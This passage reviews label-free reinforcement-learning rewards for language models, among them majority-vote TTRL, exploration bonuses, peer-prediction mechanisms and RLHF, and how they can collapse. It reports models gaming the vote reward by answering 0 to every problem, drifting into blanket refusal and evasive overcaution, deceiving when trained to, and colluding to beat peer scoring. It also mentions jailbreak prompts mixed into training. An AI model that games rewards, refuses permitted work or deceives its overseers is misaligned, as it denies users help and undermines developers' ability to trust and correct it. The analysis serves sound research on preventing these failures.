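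*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a clearer example. After 846 training steps on science questions with the vote reward, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a mechanics problem after deriving the right formula. All its samples ended in 0, so they earned the full reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* had warned in 2025 that answering 0 to every maths problem would earn the vote reward.

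These models would have earned the same reward for "I can't help with that" as for 0, if the program had counted the refusal as an answer. But at the start of training, a model is much more likely to answer a maths problem with a number than to refuse, so training is more likely to converge on a number. To see refusals win the vote, researchers need prompts that the model often refuses from the start.

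### Harmful prompts mixed into maths training

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) applied TTRL to five small models on AMC, a set of competition maths problems. They mixed in jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's safety training, with 60% as many jailbreak prompts as maths problems. The reward was the ordinary majority vote, with no KL penalty. After training, a separate classifier judged whether the models' responses to new jailbreak prompts were harmful.

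They repeated the experiment with three collections of jailbreak prompts. The results for one of them, WildJailbreak, were:

| Model | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after | Maths accuracy before | After training on maths alone | After training on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41% | 3% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36% | 2% | 24.0% | 37.7% | 32.3% |
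| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 1% | 6.2% | 10.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 16% | 22.0% | 31.5% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 0% | 6.5% | 14.0% | 6.2% |

The share of harmful responses fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt collection, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Maths accuracy was always lower than after training on maths alone, even though the mixed runs lasted longer so that the models would see just as many maths problems. In eight of the nine Llama runs, maths accuracy was lower than before any training.

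Khattar and colleagues attribute the fall in harmful responses to how the program extracted answers, which was to take the last token of each response. Refusals tend to end in the same stock phrases, so they matched each other and won votes, while harmful responses varied more and their endings seldom matched.

One result supports this explanation particularly well. With another collection of jailbreak prompts, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave harmful responses 74% of the time before training and 0% afterwards. If the vote reinforced the most common type of behaviour, harmful responses should have increased. But identical refusals could still have won the vote from a minority, as they do in the 40% example. On the same collection, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rate of harmful responses rose from 82% to 94%, so refusals don't always win the vote when they start in the minority.

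Another result is harder to attribute to the jailbreak prompts. Llama-3.2-3B's harmful responses to WildJailbreak fell from 35% to 5% when it trained on maths alone, a bigger fall than in the mixed run. Training on maths alone changed the other models' rates by at most six percentage points.

The figures also don't show how often the models refused. A classifier that looks for harmful content would presumably mark nonsense as safe, as well as refusals, and some models had begun to produce stock text. Llama-3.2-1B often answered maths problems with "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0". In one run, Llama-3-8B's maths accuracy fell to 0.0%, but the model still responded harmfully to 88% of the jailbreak prompts, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse. Khattar and colleagues didn't measure refusals of maths problems or other harmless questions, so their experiment is not evidence of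 universal refusal.

They also replaced the jailbreak prompts with 50 ordinary chatbot requests. Harmful responses rose in all five models, by 2 to 16 percentage points on the collection they tested. They suggest that the models were rewarded for following instructions and became more compliant in general. This fits the voting explanation, since models seldom refuse ordinary requests, so refusals would be too rare to win the vote. Maths accuracy was again lower than after training on maths alone, by 0.4 to 14.6 points.

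Together, the two experiments suggest that the vote reinforces whichever easily matched behaviour is common in the training mix. If safety training has already made a model too quick to refuse, the vote would have more refusals to reinforce.

### How much exploration keeps the answers alive

A developer can oppose the vote with an exploration term, which rewards the model for keeping its responses varied. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong this term has to be. They model a single question with $n$ possible responses, reward each response by the chance that another sample agrees with it, and add a term of strength $c$ that pulls all the responses towards equal probability. There are three regimes:

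- If $c$ is below $1/n$, one response ends up dominant. It is almost always the one that was most likely at the start.
- If $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, all responses end up equally likely.
- Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities.

The 40% example has seven possible responses, six answers and the refusal, so the boundaries are 0.14 and 0.29. When one response leads with a probability $M$ below one half and the others are equal, Hwang and Hwang prove that preventing its dominance requires

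$$c > \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

With $M = 0.4$, this is 0.28. We get the same number by looking at the refusal's logit, the raw score that determines its probability. The reward raises the logit at a rate of $0.4 \times 0.18 = 0.072$, and the exploration term lowers it at a rate of $c(0.4 - 1/7)$, or about $0.257c$. The two rates are equal when $c = 0.28$.

Solving the same equations for other values of $c$ gives the probabilities at which the responses settle:

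| Exploration strength $c$ | Refusal | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40% | 10% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 91% | 1.6% |
| 0.20 | 78% | 3.7% |
| 0.27 | 64% | 6.1% |
| 0.30 | 14% | 14% |

The outcome changes suddenly at an exploration strength of 0.28. Just below that, the refusal still ends up with about 60% of the probability, but just above it, the refusal has no lead. Exploration can also be weaker if it begins early. A strength of 0.19 would be enough if the refusal started at 20%, but 0.29 would be needed if it had already reached 50%.

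These figures are for the smoother agreement reward. TTRL's majority vote needs more exploration. With ten possible answers and groups of 16, Hwang and Hwang calculate boundaries of 0.36 and 0.77 for the vote, compared with 0.09 and 0.24 for the agreement reward.

Avoiding collapse this way doesn't make the model good at answering the question. At $c = 0.30$, the refusal and the six answers are all equally likely, so the model is right one time in seven. Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration that treats all responses alike never changes their order of probability, so the right answer can become as likely as the refusal but not more likely.

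#### A bonus for rare answers

The researchers also study a bonus that is simpler to add to TTRL. Each response gets an extra $-b\log s$, where $s$ is the share of the group with the same answer and $b$ sets the size of the bonus. How large $b$ has to be depends on whether the program adds the bonus before or after GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

In a group with seven refusals and one answer, the refusals win the vote, so they earn 1 and the answer earns 0. The answer's bonus is larger than a refusal's by $b\log 7$, or about $1.95b$. If the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO's division, the answer has the higher total when $1.95b > 1$, or $b > 0.51$. The division then rescales the totals without changing which response is ahead.

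If the program adds the bonus after the division, the division has already widened the gap in the vote reward from 1 to 3.02, with the refusals at an advantage of +0.38 and the answer at −2.65. The bonus has to make up this larger gap, so $b$ has to be above 1.55. A model that hasn't yet settled on one response needs a slightly smaller bonus, about 1.38 in their calculation for free-form answers.

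They tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, chosen so that the model's most common answer at the start was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, 66–79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto a single answer after 200 steps. Adding $b = 0.6$ before the division reduced this to at most 1.9% in each of six runs, while adding the same bonus after the division left it at 62–77%.

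| Measure | Before training | Vote reward alone | With the bonus before the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one response | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| Problems with a right answer in 32 responses | not given | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy when a second model picks the best of 32 | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept right answers available on more problems, but it removed almost all of the improvement in ordinary accuracy. Even when a second model chose among the responses, the untrained model did better than either trained one. The bonus is hard to justify here, then, unless a later stage of training can use the extra right answers.

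The experiment provides little direct evidence about refusals, because responses without an answer were excluded from the vote and given a fixed advantage of −0.1. That small penalty may discourage refusals more than the bonus does. Unlike exploration, the penalty treats refusals differently from answers, so it could in principle change which response is most likely.

### Stopping early and training on few questions

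Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training before accuracy falls, using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when. The vote reward can't show when to stop, because it rises while accuracy collapses. To catch refusals, the developer would also need to track coverage, as in the previous section.

When He and colleagues trained seven models with the vote reward, the share of rewards that agreed with an answer key fell below 1% after 34 to 383 steps, depending on the model. They also tuned five label-free reward methods, including some that reward the model's confidence instead of agreement. Performance eventually declined in nearly every setting, and the most stable ones lasted about 1,000 steps.

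Over 600 steps, Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable when trained on 32 or 128 maths problems but collapsed with 512 or more. He et al. think that training on few problems makes narrow changes to the model that don't affect its general behaviour. Its KL divergence from the starting model was about half as large with 32 problems as with 512.

Stopping early would limit the spread of refusals, but probably wouldn't protect the training questions. The vote reward for the 32 problems approached 1, so the model had settled on one answer to nearly all of them. If its most common response to a problem had been a refusal, it would presumably have settled on that. In the 40% example, refusals become more likely from the first update, and stopping early only limits the increase.

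Training on a small set of prompts can still make a model worse at other questions. Khattar and colleagues' mixtures contained only about 130 prompts, but training on them reduced the accuracy of some Llama models to nearly zero. The prompts were more varied than He and colleagues' maths problems, and the models were different, so it isn't clear which difference caused the damage.

He et al. conclude that rewards based only on a model's own outputs can't keep improving it indefinitely, since they reinforce what the model already believes. They recommend rewards based on checking something outside the model's preferences. In one test, two Qwen models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, then check their own solutions. Rewarding solutions that passed this check worked much better than rewarding confidence. A refusal contains no calculation to check, so it should fail, although a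 model that grades itself could learn to pass it.

### A different way to find the consensus

Other methods keep the agreement reward but change how the program chooses the winner. In *CoRE*, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) replace the vote count with a measure of how strongly responses support each other. Two responses support each other only if they give the same answer. The support is stronger if their reasoning uses similar words and if the model assigned high probability to the text as it wrote it. The program looks for the group of responses with the strongest mutual support.

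A minority can win under this rule if it is coherent enough. Leaving confidence aside, a group of $k$ responses beats a larger group of $m$ only if its average support is more than $(m-1)/(k-1)$ times as strong. For 8 right answers to beat 24 identical wrong ones, their average support must be more than about 3.3 times as strong. Higher confidence in the right answers lowers this threshold.

In tests on seven models, mainly with maths problems, CoRE raised accuracy by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for TTRL. It helped most where the vote was uncertain, by up to 7.5 points, and needed 54–70% fewer steps to reach TTRL's final accuracy. But on a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did worse with CoRE (23.6%) than with TTRL (27.6%).

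CoRE would probably make stock refusals more likely to win. In the 40% example, 60 samples would include 24 refusals and 6 copies of the right answer, so the right answer would need support 4.6 times as strong to win. The refusals use exactly the same words, so their similarity is already at the maximum. The right answer would have to make up the whole difference through higher confidence, but a model is often more confident in a short stock phrase than in a long calculation. This is an inference from the formulas, as Mehrish and Vascon didn't test questions that models tend to refuse.

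### Leaving refusals out of the vote

The most direct fix is to exclude refusals from the vote. Shafayat and colleagues' program already does this on maths problems by counting only responses from which it can extract an answer, and it discards a question if no response has one. A refusal can't win such a vote, but their maths experiments don't show what would happen on questions that the model often refuses.

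In the closest test, Khattar and colleagues tried a filter that gives every response to a question zero reward if the winning answer isn't a number, so the question has no effect on the model. The filter worked with Qwen2.5-0.5B and one of the jailbreak collections. The share of harmful responses no longer fell, and the model kept its gains in maths. This result covers only one small model and one mixture, and the filter failed in two other tests, where the researchers had designed the prompts to get past it.

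In the 40% example, refusals win nearly every vote among 64 samples under the filter, so training skips the question and the model keeps refusing it 40% of the time. Under Shafayat and colleagues' rule, the six answers are equally likely to win, so the right one wins only one time in six. Training then rewards what is effectively a random guess and makes refusals less likely, even though "I don't know" might be the best response to such a question.

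GRPO would reinforce that guess strongly because, as with rare abstentions, each winning response gets a larger advantage when fewer responses share the winning answer. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore proposes rewarding the winning answer only when it has a large share of the vote and a clear lead. This wouldn't stop refusals by itself, because identical refusals can meet both conditions. Combined with Shafayat and colleagues' rule, though, it would prevent the model from being rewarded for a random guess in the 40% example. No published experiment appears to have tested the combination on questions that models often refuse.

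If the program records a missing answer as an empty string and still counts it as a vote, all refusals match, whatever their wording, which could undo the repair. When Khattar and colleagues extracted answers this way, harmful responses fell further in some preliminary runs, but not consistently across models and prompts.

Refusals are also harder to exclude outside mathematics, because a program can't identify an answer by looking for a number. He et al. note that many general tasks have no suitable rule for deciding whether two responses agree. Two good essays on the same question may have almost no sentences in common, while two refusals may be identical, so a program that compares wording would find agreement mainly among the refusals.

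## Rewarding agreement between separate answerers only above chance

A majority vote compares one model's samples with each other. A developer can instead ask two separate models the same questions and reward them when their answers agree. Researchers in peer prediction study the human version of this setup, in which people are paid for reports that nobody can check. For example, the organizers of an online course may want students to grade each other's essays carefully when no teacher will also grade them. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 payment rules for such situations.

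The simplest rule is output agreement, which rewards two people if their reports match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game in which two players saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same label. Lehmann points out that the rule discourages people from using knowledge that their partner may lack. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better by typing "lynx" if the partner probably doesn't know the species. The best report is therefore one that the partner is certain to give.

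### Matching alone pays most for a shared refusal

Suppose two models answer multiple-choice questions. Each chooses A on 40% of the questions, B on 30%, C on 20% and D on 10%, and they choose the same option 70% of the time. Whichever option one model believes is right, the other is most likely to choose the same one. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, because if either model answers honestly, the other does best by answering honestly too. When both answer honestly, each earns 0.70 points per question.

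If both models always reply "I can't answer that", they match every time and earn the maximum of 1 point per question. This is an equilibrium too, because a model that answers while the other refuses earns nothing. The models would get the same score if both always answered A.

The higher payment doesn't guarantee that training ends in refusal. If the second model answers with probability $p$, whatever the question, an answer from the first model matches with probability $0.7p$ and a refusal with probability $1-p$. Answering pays more if

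$$0.7p > 1-p, \qquad \text{or } p > 0.59$$

The reward therefore pushes two models that answer nearly everything towards answering, on average, but it pushes two models that already refuse more than 41% of the questions towards refusing them all.

Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, show how rewarding output agreement can lead graders to give the same report every time, even if their reports are informative at first. In their example, graders form an impression of an essay on a fine scale, with an average of 0, and must report "high" or "low". The designer tells them to report "high" if their impression is above 0.1. A grader whose impression is 0.11 expects another grader to report "high" only 48% of the time, so "low" has a higher expected reward. As graders near the cutoff switch to "low", the cutoff rises, and graders near the new cutoff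 have a reason to switch too. Eventually everyone reports "low" for every essay. However, when impressions fall into two well-separated clusters, a cutoff between them can be stable.

### Subtracting the matches expected by chance

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a repair for questions with two possible answers. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extend it to more answers. Applied to two models, the rule works as follows:

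1. Both models answer a set of similar questions, without knowing which ones the program will use for which step.
2. The program picks a question that both answered and pays 1 point if the reports match.
3. It then picks one other question from the first model and a different one from the second, and deducts 1 point if those two reports match.

The expected payment is the chance-corrected agreement: how often the models match on the same question, minus how often they match on different questions. Kong, Ma and Wu (2019), in *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust*, give a version that averages over all $N$ questions instead of picking a few. If the models' reports on question $i$ are $a_i$ and $b_i$, each model earns

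$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[a_i = b_i] \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \mathbb{1}[a_i = b_j]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the reports match and 0 otherwise.

In the multiple-choice example, honest answers to different questions match with probability $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.30$. The two rules then pay:

| What the models do | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Output agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
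|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 70% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Both always refuse | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Both always answer A | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| One always refuses, the other answers | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Each refuses half the questions at random | 42.5% | 32.5% | 0.425 | 0.10 |

A model that always refuses gets a reward of 0 whatever the other model does. This stays true if the developer sets a different reward for matching refusals or adds a fixed bonus for refusing, because the program subtracts the same amount in step 3. The developer therefore doesn't have to find a safe reward for refusing, as with the scoring rules described earlier.

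Kong and colleagues explain this correction using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one report helps predict another. The reward estimates a form of mutual information that a model can't increase by distorting or discarding what it knows. A model that refuses every question gets no reward, because its constant answer doesn't help predict the other answerer's reports.

### What "informed truthfulness" guarantees

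Rewarding exact matches above chance works well when the possible answers are clearly distinct, but less well for essay grades, because a grader who would give a 1 is often paired with one who would give a 2. Both can then earn more by reporting 1 whether they would give a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from online courses, covering 104 questions. The condition that makes exact matching safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

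Their solution, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, changes what counts as a match. For each pair of observations $i$ and $j$, it uses the difference

$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i,j) - P(i)P(j)$$

Here $P(i,j)$ is the probability that the first party observes $i$ and the second observes $j$ on the same question, and $P(i)P(j)$ is what it would be if the two observations were independent. Reports count as matching if $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive, so a 1 and a 2 might count as a match, while a 1 and a 5 would not. In the multiple-choice example, if only identical answers occur together more often than they would by chance, the rule reduces to exact matching.

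Shnayder and colleagues prove that this mechanism is informed-truthful, which means two things:

- No pair of strategies has a higher expected payment than honest reporting by both parties.
- Another pair of strategies can equal that payment only if both parties' reports depend on what they observed.

Always refusing therefore earns strictly less reward than honest reporting, even if both models do it. The guarantee still allows some distorted but informative strategies, such as reporting "ape" for every monkey, to earn as much as honest reporting. It also compares average rewards, so universal refusal can remain an equilibrium. If one model refuses everything, the other earns 0 whatever it does, so it can't gain by answering.

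The guarantee also does not cover correctness. Two models that share a misconception will agree above chance and earn points for it. A model that answers "I don't know" only when it can't answer the question can also earn points, as long as the two models tend to be unable to answer the same questions.

### A version for free text

Two models may explain the same correct answer in entirely different words, so exact matching is of little use for long responses. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, instead measure how much one response helps a third model, called the expert, to predict another. If response $A$ comes from the model being scored and response $B$ from another participant, $A$ earns

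$$\log \Pr(B \mid A) - \log \Pr(B)$$

The expert reads the question in both cases but sees $A$ only in the first. If seeing $A$ quadruples the probability the expert assigns to the exact text of $B$, $A$ scores $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If it halves that probability, $A$ scores about $-0.69$. Each response's rank depends on its average score across pairs of participants and experts. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) uses a closely related quantity, pointwise mutual information, to evaluate models' judgments when no reference answer exists.

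A participant that gives the same refusal to every question scores 0 if the expert's probabilities are accurate, because the refusal gives no information about $B$, so $\Pr(B \mid A) = \Pr(B)$ and the logarithms cancel. If every participant always refuses in the same words, both probabilities are 1 and the score is $\log 1 - \log 1 = 0$. A language model acting as the expert might still change its prediction slightly after reading a refusal. Qiu and colleagues show the expert three earlier questions with the participants' answers, which should help it recognise a participant that always refuses.

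#### Training a deceptive model to answer truthfully

In their training experiment, they first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to reverse this with direct preference optimization on 120,000 pairs of answers, each with one high-scoring and one low-scoring answer. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects, which they rewrote to require free-form answers. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, one of them instructed to deceive, and SmolLM-135M, a model about 60 times smaller, was the expert. For comparison, they built other training pairs from the scores of a language-model judge, either SmolLM-135M or Mistral-7B.

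Training on the peer prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on either judge's scores, even though Mistral-7B is about 50 times larger than the expert. The training did not use the reference answers.

Small experts also did well in other tests. When participants were 5 to 20 times larger than the judge, the judge's scores were worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive answers. With SmolLM-360M as the expert, the honest version of Qwen2.5-3B scored higher than its deceptive version on 80.4% of questions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on the response it reads, so an honest response helps it more and a deceptive one does more damage.

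The scores are less reliable for judging whether an individual answer is correct. The table gives the correlation between score and correctness for answers from four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, so their sign and how the columns compare matter more than their size.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Language-model judge |
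|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer would therefore need some questions with known answers to choose an expert, and Qiu and colleagues recommend using them.

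The experiments didn't test refusals. The participants were told to answer honestly or to deceive, and a filter removed caveats from the deceptive answers. The recovered accuracy shows that the trained model was still answering, since refusals would not have counted as correct. The same training also reportedly had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so it apparently didn't cause a collapse there either. But the training used a fixed set of answer pairs, so several models couldn't adapt to each other's new answers over thousands of updates, which is how they could learn to refuse together.

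### From an equilibrium to a training result

The proofs say which behaviour pays best, but gradient training may end somewhere else. In the multiple-choice example, suppose the models answer with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, whatever the question. Their refusals match as often across questions as on the same one, so they cancel, and the expected reward is

$$0.4\,p_1 p_2$$

The slope with respect to $p_1$ is $0.4\,p_2$, which is positive whenever the other model answers any questions. Chance correction therefore pushes both models towards answering from any starting point except complete refusal, while output agreement does so only when they answer more than 59% of the time.

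This reward only weakly pushes the models toward answering when both rarely answer. If training adjusts each model through the variable $v$ from the section on the KL penalty, two models that start out answering 10% of the time need about 180 units of training time to reach 50%, and two that start at 1% need about 13,000. Recovery takes even longer than it would with an answer key because each model's learning depends on the other answering the same question. A developer should therefore introduce this reward while the models still answer most questions.

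Frongillo and colleagues similarly find that, under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, outcomes in which all graders give the same report become unstable. In their main example, graders move away from these outcomes after any small deviation and settle at a cutoff that makes half the essays "high" and half "low", regardless of where the designer wanted the cutoff.

Gradient training has used a similar objective in image classification. *Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation* (2018) trained a network to assign related images to the same class by maximising the mutual information between the two assignments. This objective also rewards using a variety of classes, so putting every image in one class doesn't maximise it, even though all pairs would agree. For language models, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models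 via Peer Elicitation Games*, prove that a group of models judging another model's answers converges to a truthful equilibrium. Their method leaves the models' parameters unchanged, so the proof doesn't cover fine-tuning.

#### Different beliefs and collusion

The main theorem of Qiu and colleagues assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they have the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Under this assumption, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. For cases where priors differ, Qiu and colleagues prove the weaker result that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts, drawn from the same population.

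"Enough" can be a large number. It depends mainly on the ratio $K = (I_0 + L_0)/\epsilon$, where $I_0$ limits how strongly one answer can predict another, $L_0$ limits how far priors can differ and $\epsilon$ is the most that anyone could gain by deviating. If there are $a$ possible answers and the guarantee may fail with probability $\delta$, the number of participants and the number of experts must each be at least

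$$16K\log(K + a/\delta)$$

If there are four possible answers and $I_0 + L_0 = 5$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, then $K$ is 50 and the formula requires about 3,900 participants and 3,900 experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its success is evidence for the method but doesn't follow from the theorem.

Rules that compare answers across many questions rely less on shared beliefs. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) lets participants hold different priors as long as they all know that the questions are similar a priori.

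Neither theorem from Qiu and colleagues covers participants who coordinate their answers. In one test, they put one, two or three deceptive models in a group of four. With Mistral-7B as the expert, honest models scored higher when one model was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when there were two or three of them. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M, honest models generally still scored higher when two models were deceptive, and results with three were mixed.

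Models can coordinate without communicating. Copies of one model share its habits, including which questions it refuses, so a developer who trains a model against its own copies starts with correlated refusals. Using models from different families should reduce this correlation, though similar safety training may give them similar habits.

### Refusing one topic can survive the correction

The guarantees for multi-question rules assume that the questions look alike before anyone works on them. Shnayder and colleagues rely on presenting the questions to each party in a random order, so that the parties can't coordinate their strategies on a particular question. Two language models can still coordinate, because both can read the question and use any feature of it as a signal.

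Shnayder and colleagues describe people who label pictures by the colour of the top-left pixel, and Frongillo and colleagues mention graders who base their reports on an essay's first word. Suppose our two models choose A, B, C or D based on the question's first letter, using each option equally often. Their answers always match on the same question and match 25% of the time on different questions, so they earn 0.75, compared with 0.40 for honest answers. According to Shnayder and colleagues, such a strategy can't earn a higher reward than honest answers if the intended observations are sufficiently correlated and varied. But two models can agree perfectly about a question's first letter, while their honest answers usually differ on some questions.

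A question's topic could work the same way for refusals. The sources don't discuss this case, so what follows is an inference from their formulas. Suppose both models refuse every question on one topic, such as medicine, and answer all others honestly. If that topic makes up a share $s$ of the questions, and the remaining answers match as before, the corrected score is

$$[s + 0.7(1-s)] - [s^2 + 0.3(1-s)^2] = (1-s)(0.4+1.3s)$$

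| Share of questions both models refuse | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | 30.0% | 0.40 |
| 20% | 76.0% | 23.2% | 0.53 |
| 35% | 80.5% | 24.9% | 0.56 |
| 70% | 91.0% | 51.7% | 0.39 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Refusing every question on the topic brings a higher reward than answering every question, unless the topic makes up more than about 69% of all questions. The refusals always match each other within the topic but seldom match a report on a randomly chosen question, so the correction for chance agreement subtracts little.

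A model that starts refusing a topic alone loses points, so training wouldn't create this pattern from nothing. It could strengthen one that exists already. If the topic makes up 20% of the questions, and the second model refuses a fraction $u$ of them at random, a refusal by the first model on this topic earns

$$u - 0.2u = 0.8u$$

An answer earns

$$0.7(1-u) - 0.3(1-0.2u) = 0.4 - 0.64u$$

Refusing therefore earns a higher reward once $u$ exceeds 28%, compared with 41% under plain output agreement. Chance correction removes the reward for refusing everything, but it makes a shared refusal of one topic easier to reinforce, because refusals are rare elsewhere. Safety-trained models that already refuse a third of medical questions could learn from this reward to refuse all of them.

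The direct fix is to calculate chance agreement separately for each topic. A refusal of a medical question then loses points according to how often the other model refuses other medical questions, so it earns $u - u = 0$. An honest answer earns $(0.7-0.3)(1-u)$, which is positive unless the other model always refuses. The developer still has to choose the topics correctly. If the models refuse all questions about drug doses and the program compares them with medical questions in general, the same incentive to refuse returns on a smaller scale. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) studies a setting in which participants know what type of task they face, and defines truthfulness against strategies that depend on the type.

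The guarantees also assume that a participant applies the same rule independently to every question. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) states this assumption explicitly for the rules it analyses. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) considers participants who look at all their questions before choosing any reports. A developer can prevent this planning by putting each question in a separate conversation, but the model will still see each question's topic.

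The free-text score gives some protection against rewarding refusals because the expert is given the question before making either prediction. If it can predict that the other model refuses medical questions, it gives a refusal a probability near 1 with or without the first model's response, so the first model's refusal scores almost nothing. But if seeing the first model refuse raises the expert's probability of a refusal from 0.2 to 0.9, that refusal scores $\log(0.9/0.2)$, or about 1.5. Small experts were the best at exposing deception, but they may be worse at detecting a pattern of refusals from three example questions.

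Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown suggested in 2016 that designers check a random fraction of reports against the truth, as another way to encourage effort. The developer of a language model could include questions with known answers in every topic and reward correct answers to them. A model that refused a whole topic would then lose points on that topic's check questions, if it couldn't tell them apart from the other questions.

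## Raters and reward models that favour refusals

Developers of chat assistants more often reward a model for responses that people approve of than for matching another model's reports, as peer prediction does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. A refusal needs other matching refusals to win a majority vote, but it can win this comparison on its own because it gives raters nothing harmful to object to.

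Reward models usually express a preference as a difference in points. If responses $A$ and $B$ score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_B - r_A}}$$

When someone asks for help with a crime, most raters rightly prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. If 90% of raters do, the refusal scores about 2.2 points ($\log 9$) higher than the answer.

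Suppose the assistant can't yet tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them, so it has to answer or refuse the whole group. Refusing gains 2.2 points on each harmful request. If 90% of raters prefer an answer to the harmless ones, refusing loses 2.2 points on each of those. Refusing the whole group scores higher than answering it if more than half of the requests are harmful. If 99% of raters prefer a refusal on the harmful requests, refusing gains 4.6 points on each, and it scores higher once harmful requests exceed about 32% of the group.

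Whether training favours blanket refusal depends on the share of harmful prompts in the training data, not in ordinary use. Developers collect harmful prompts on purpose, so that share can be higher in training. If every sensitive-looking prompt in training is harmful, refusing anything that looks sensitive scores best in training, however rare real misuse is.

Refusals can also spread through the update itself. When training reinforces a refusal $y$ to prompt $x$ with advantage $A$, the log-probability of the same refusal to another prompt $x'$ changes by roughly

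$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x') \approx \eta A \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The dot product tends to be large when the model processes the two prompts in similar ways, so a refusal that is right for one prompt becomes more likely for its harmless neighbours.

### Anthropic's evasive assistants

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness and trained models on both. Many of their early models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

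"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" concludes that its model was optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. By the end of training, the model's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary. Replying "I can't answer that" to a harmful prompt was probably enough for a very good score, and a model can learn that reply more easily than it can learn to be helpful.

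Their data made the problem worse. Workers in the harmlessness conversations tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of its two responses, so that the researchers could explore its weaknesses. The comparisons therefore showed what to avoid, but beyond the first turn they showed little about how to reply well to a harmful request. The researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator" model that would explain what was wrong with a request and perhaps talk the user out of it. In the meantime, they partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

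The KL penalty did little to restrain the model. Its weight was 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100, so it usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward, while a refusal gains 2.2 points when 90% of raters prefer it. Bai, Jones and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) traced the evasiveness to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts. The earlier assistant often refused controversial questions, a problem that recurs when models are rewarded for political balance. After one objectionable request, it could also get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

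A language model, guided by a short list of written principles, replaced the human raters for harmlessness. The people who compared the finished models also received new instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses.

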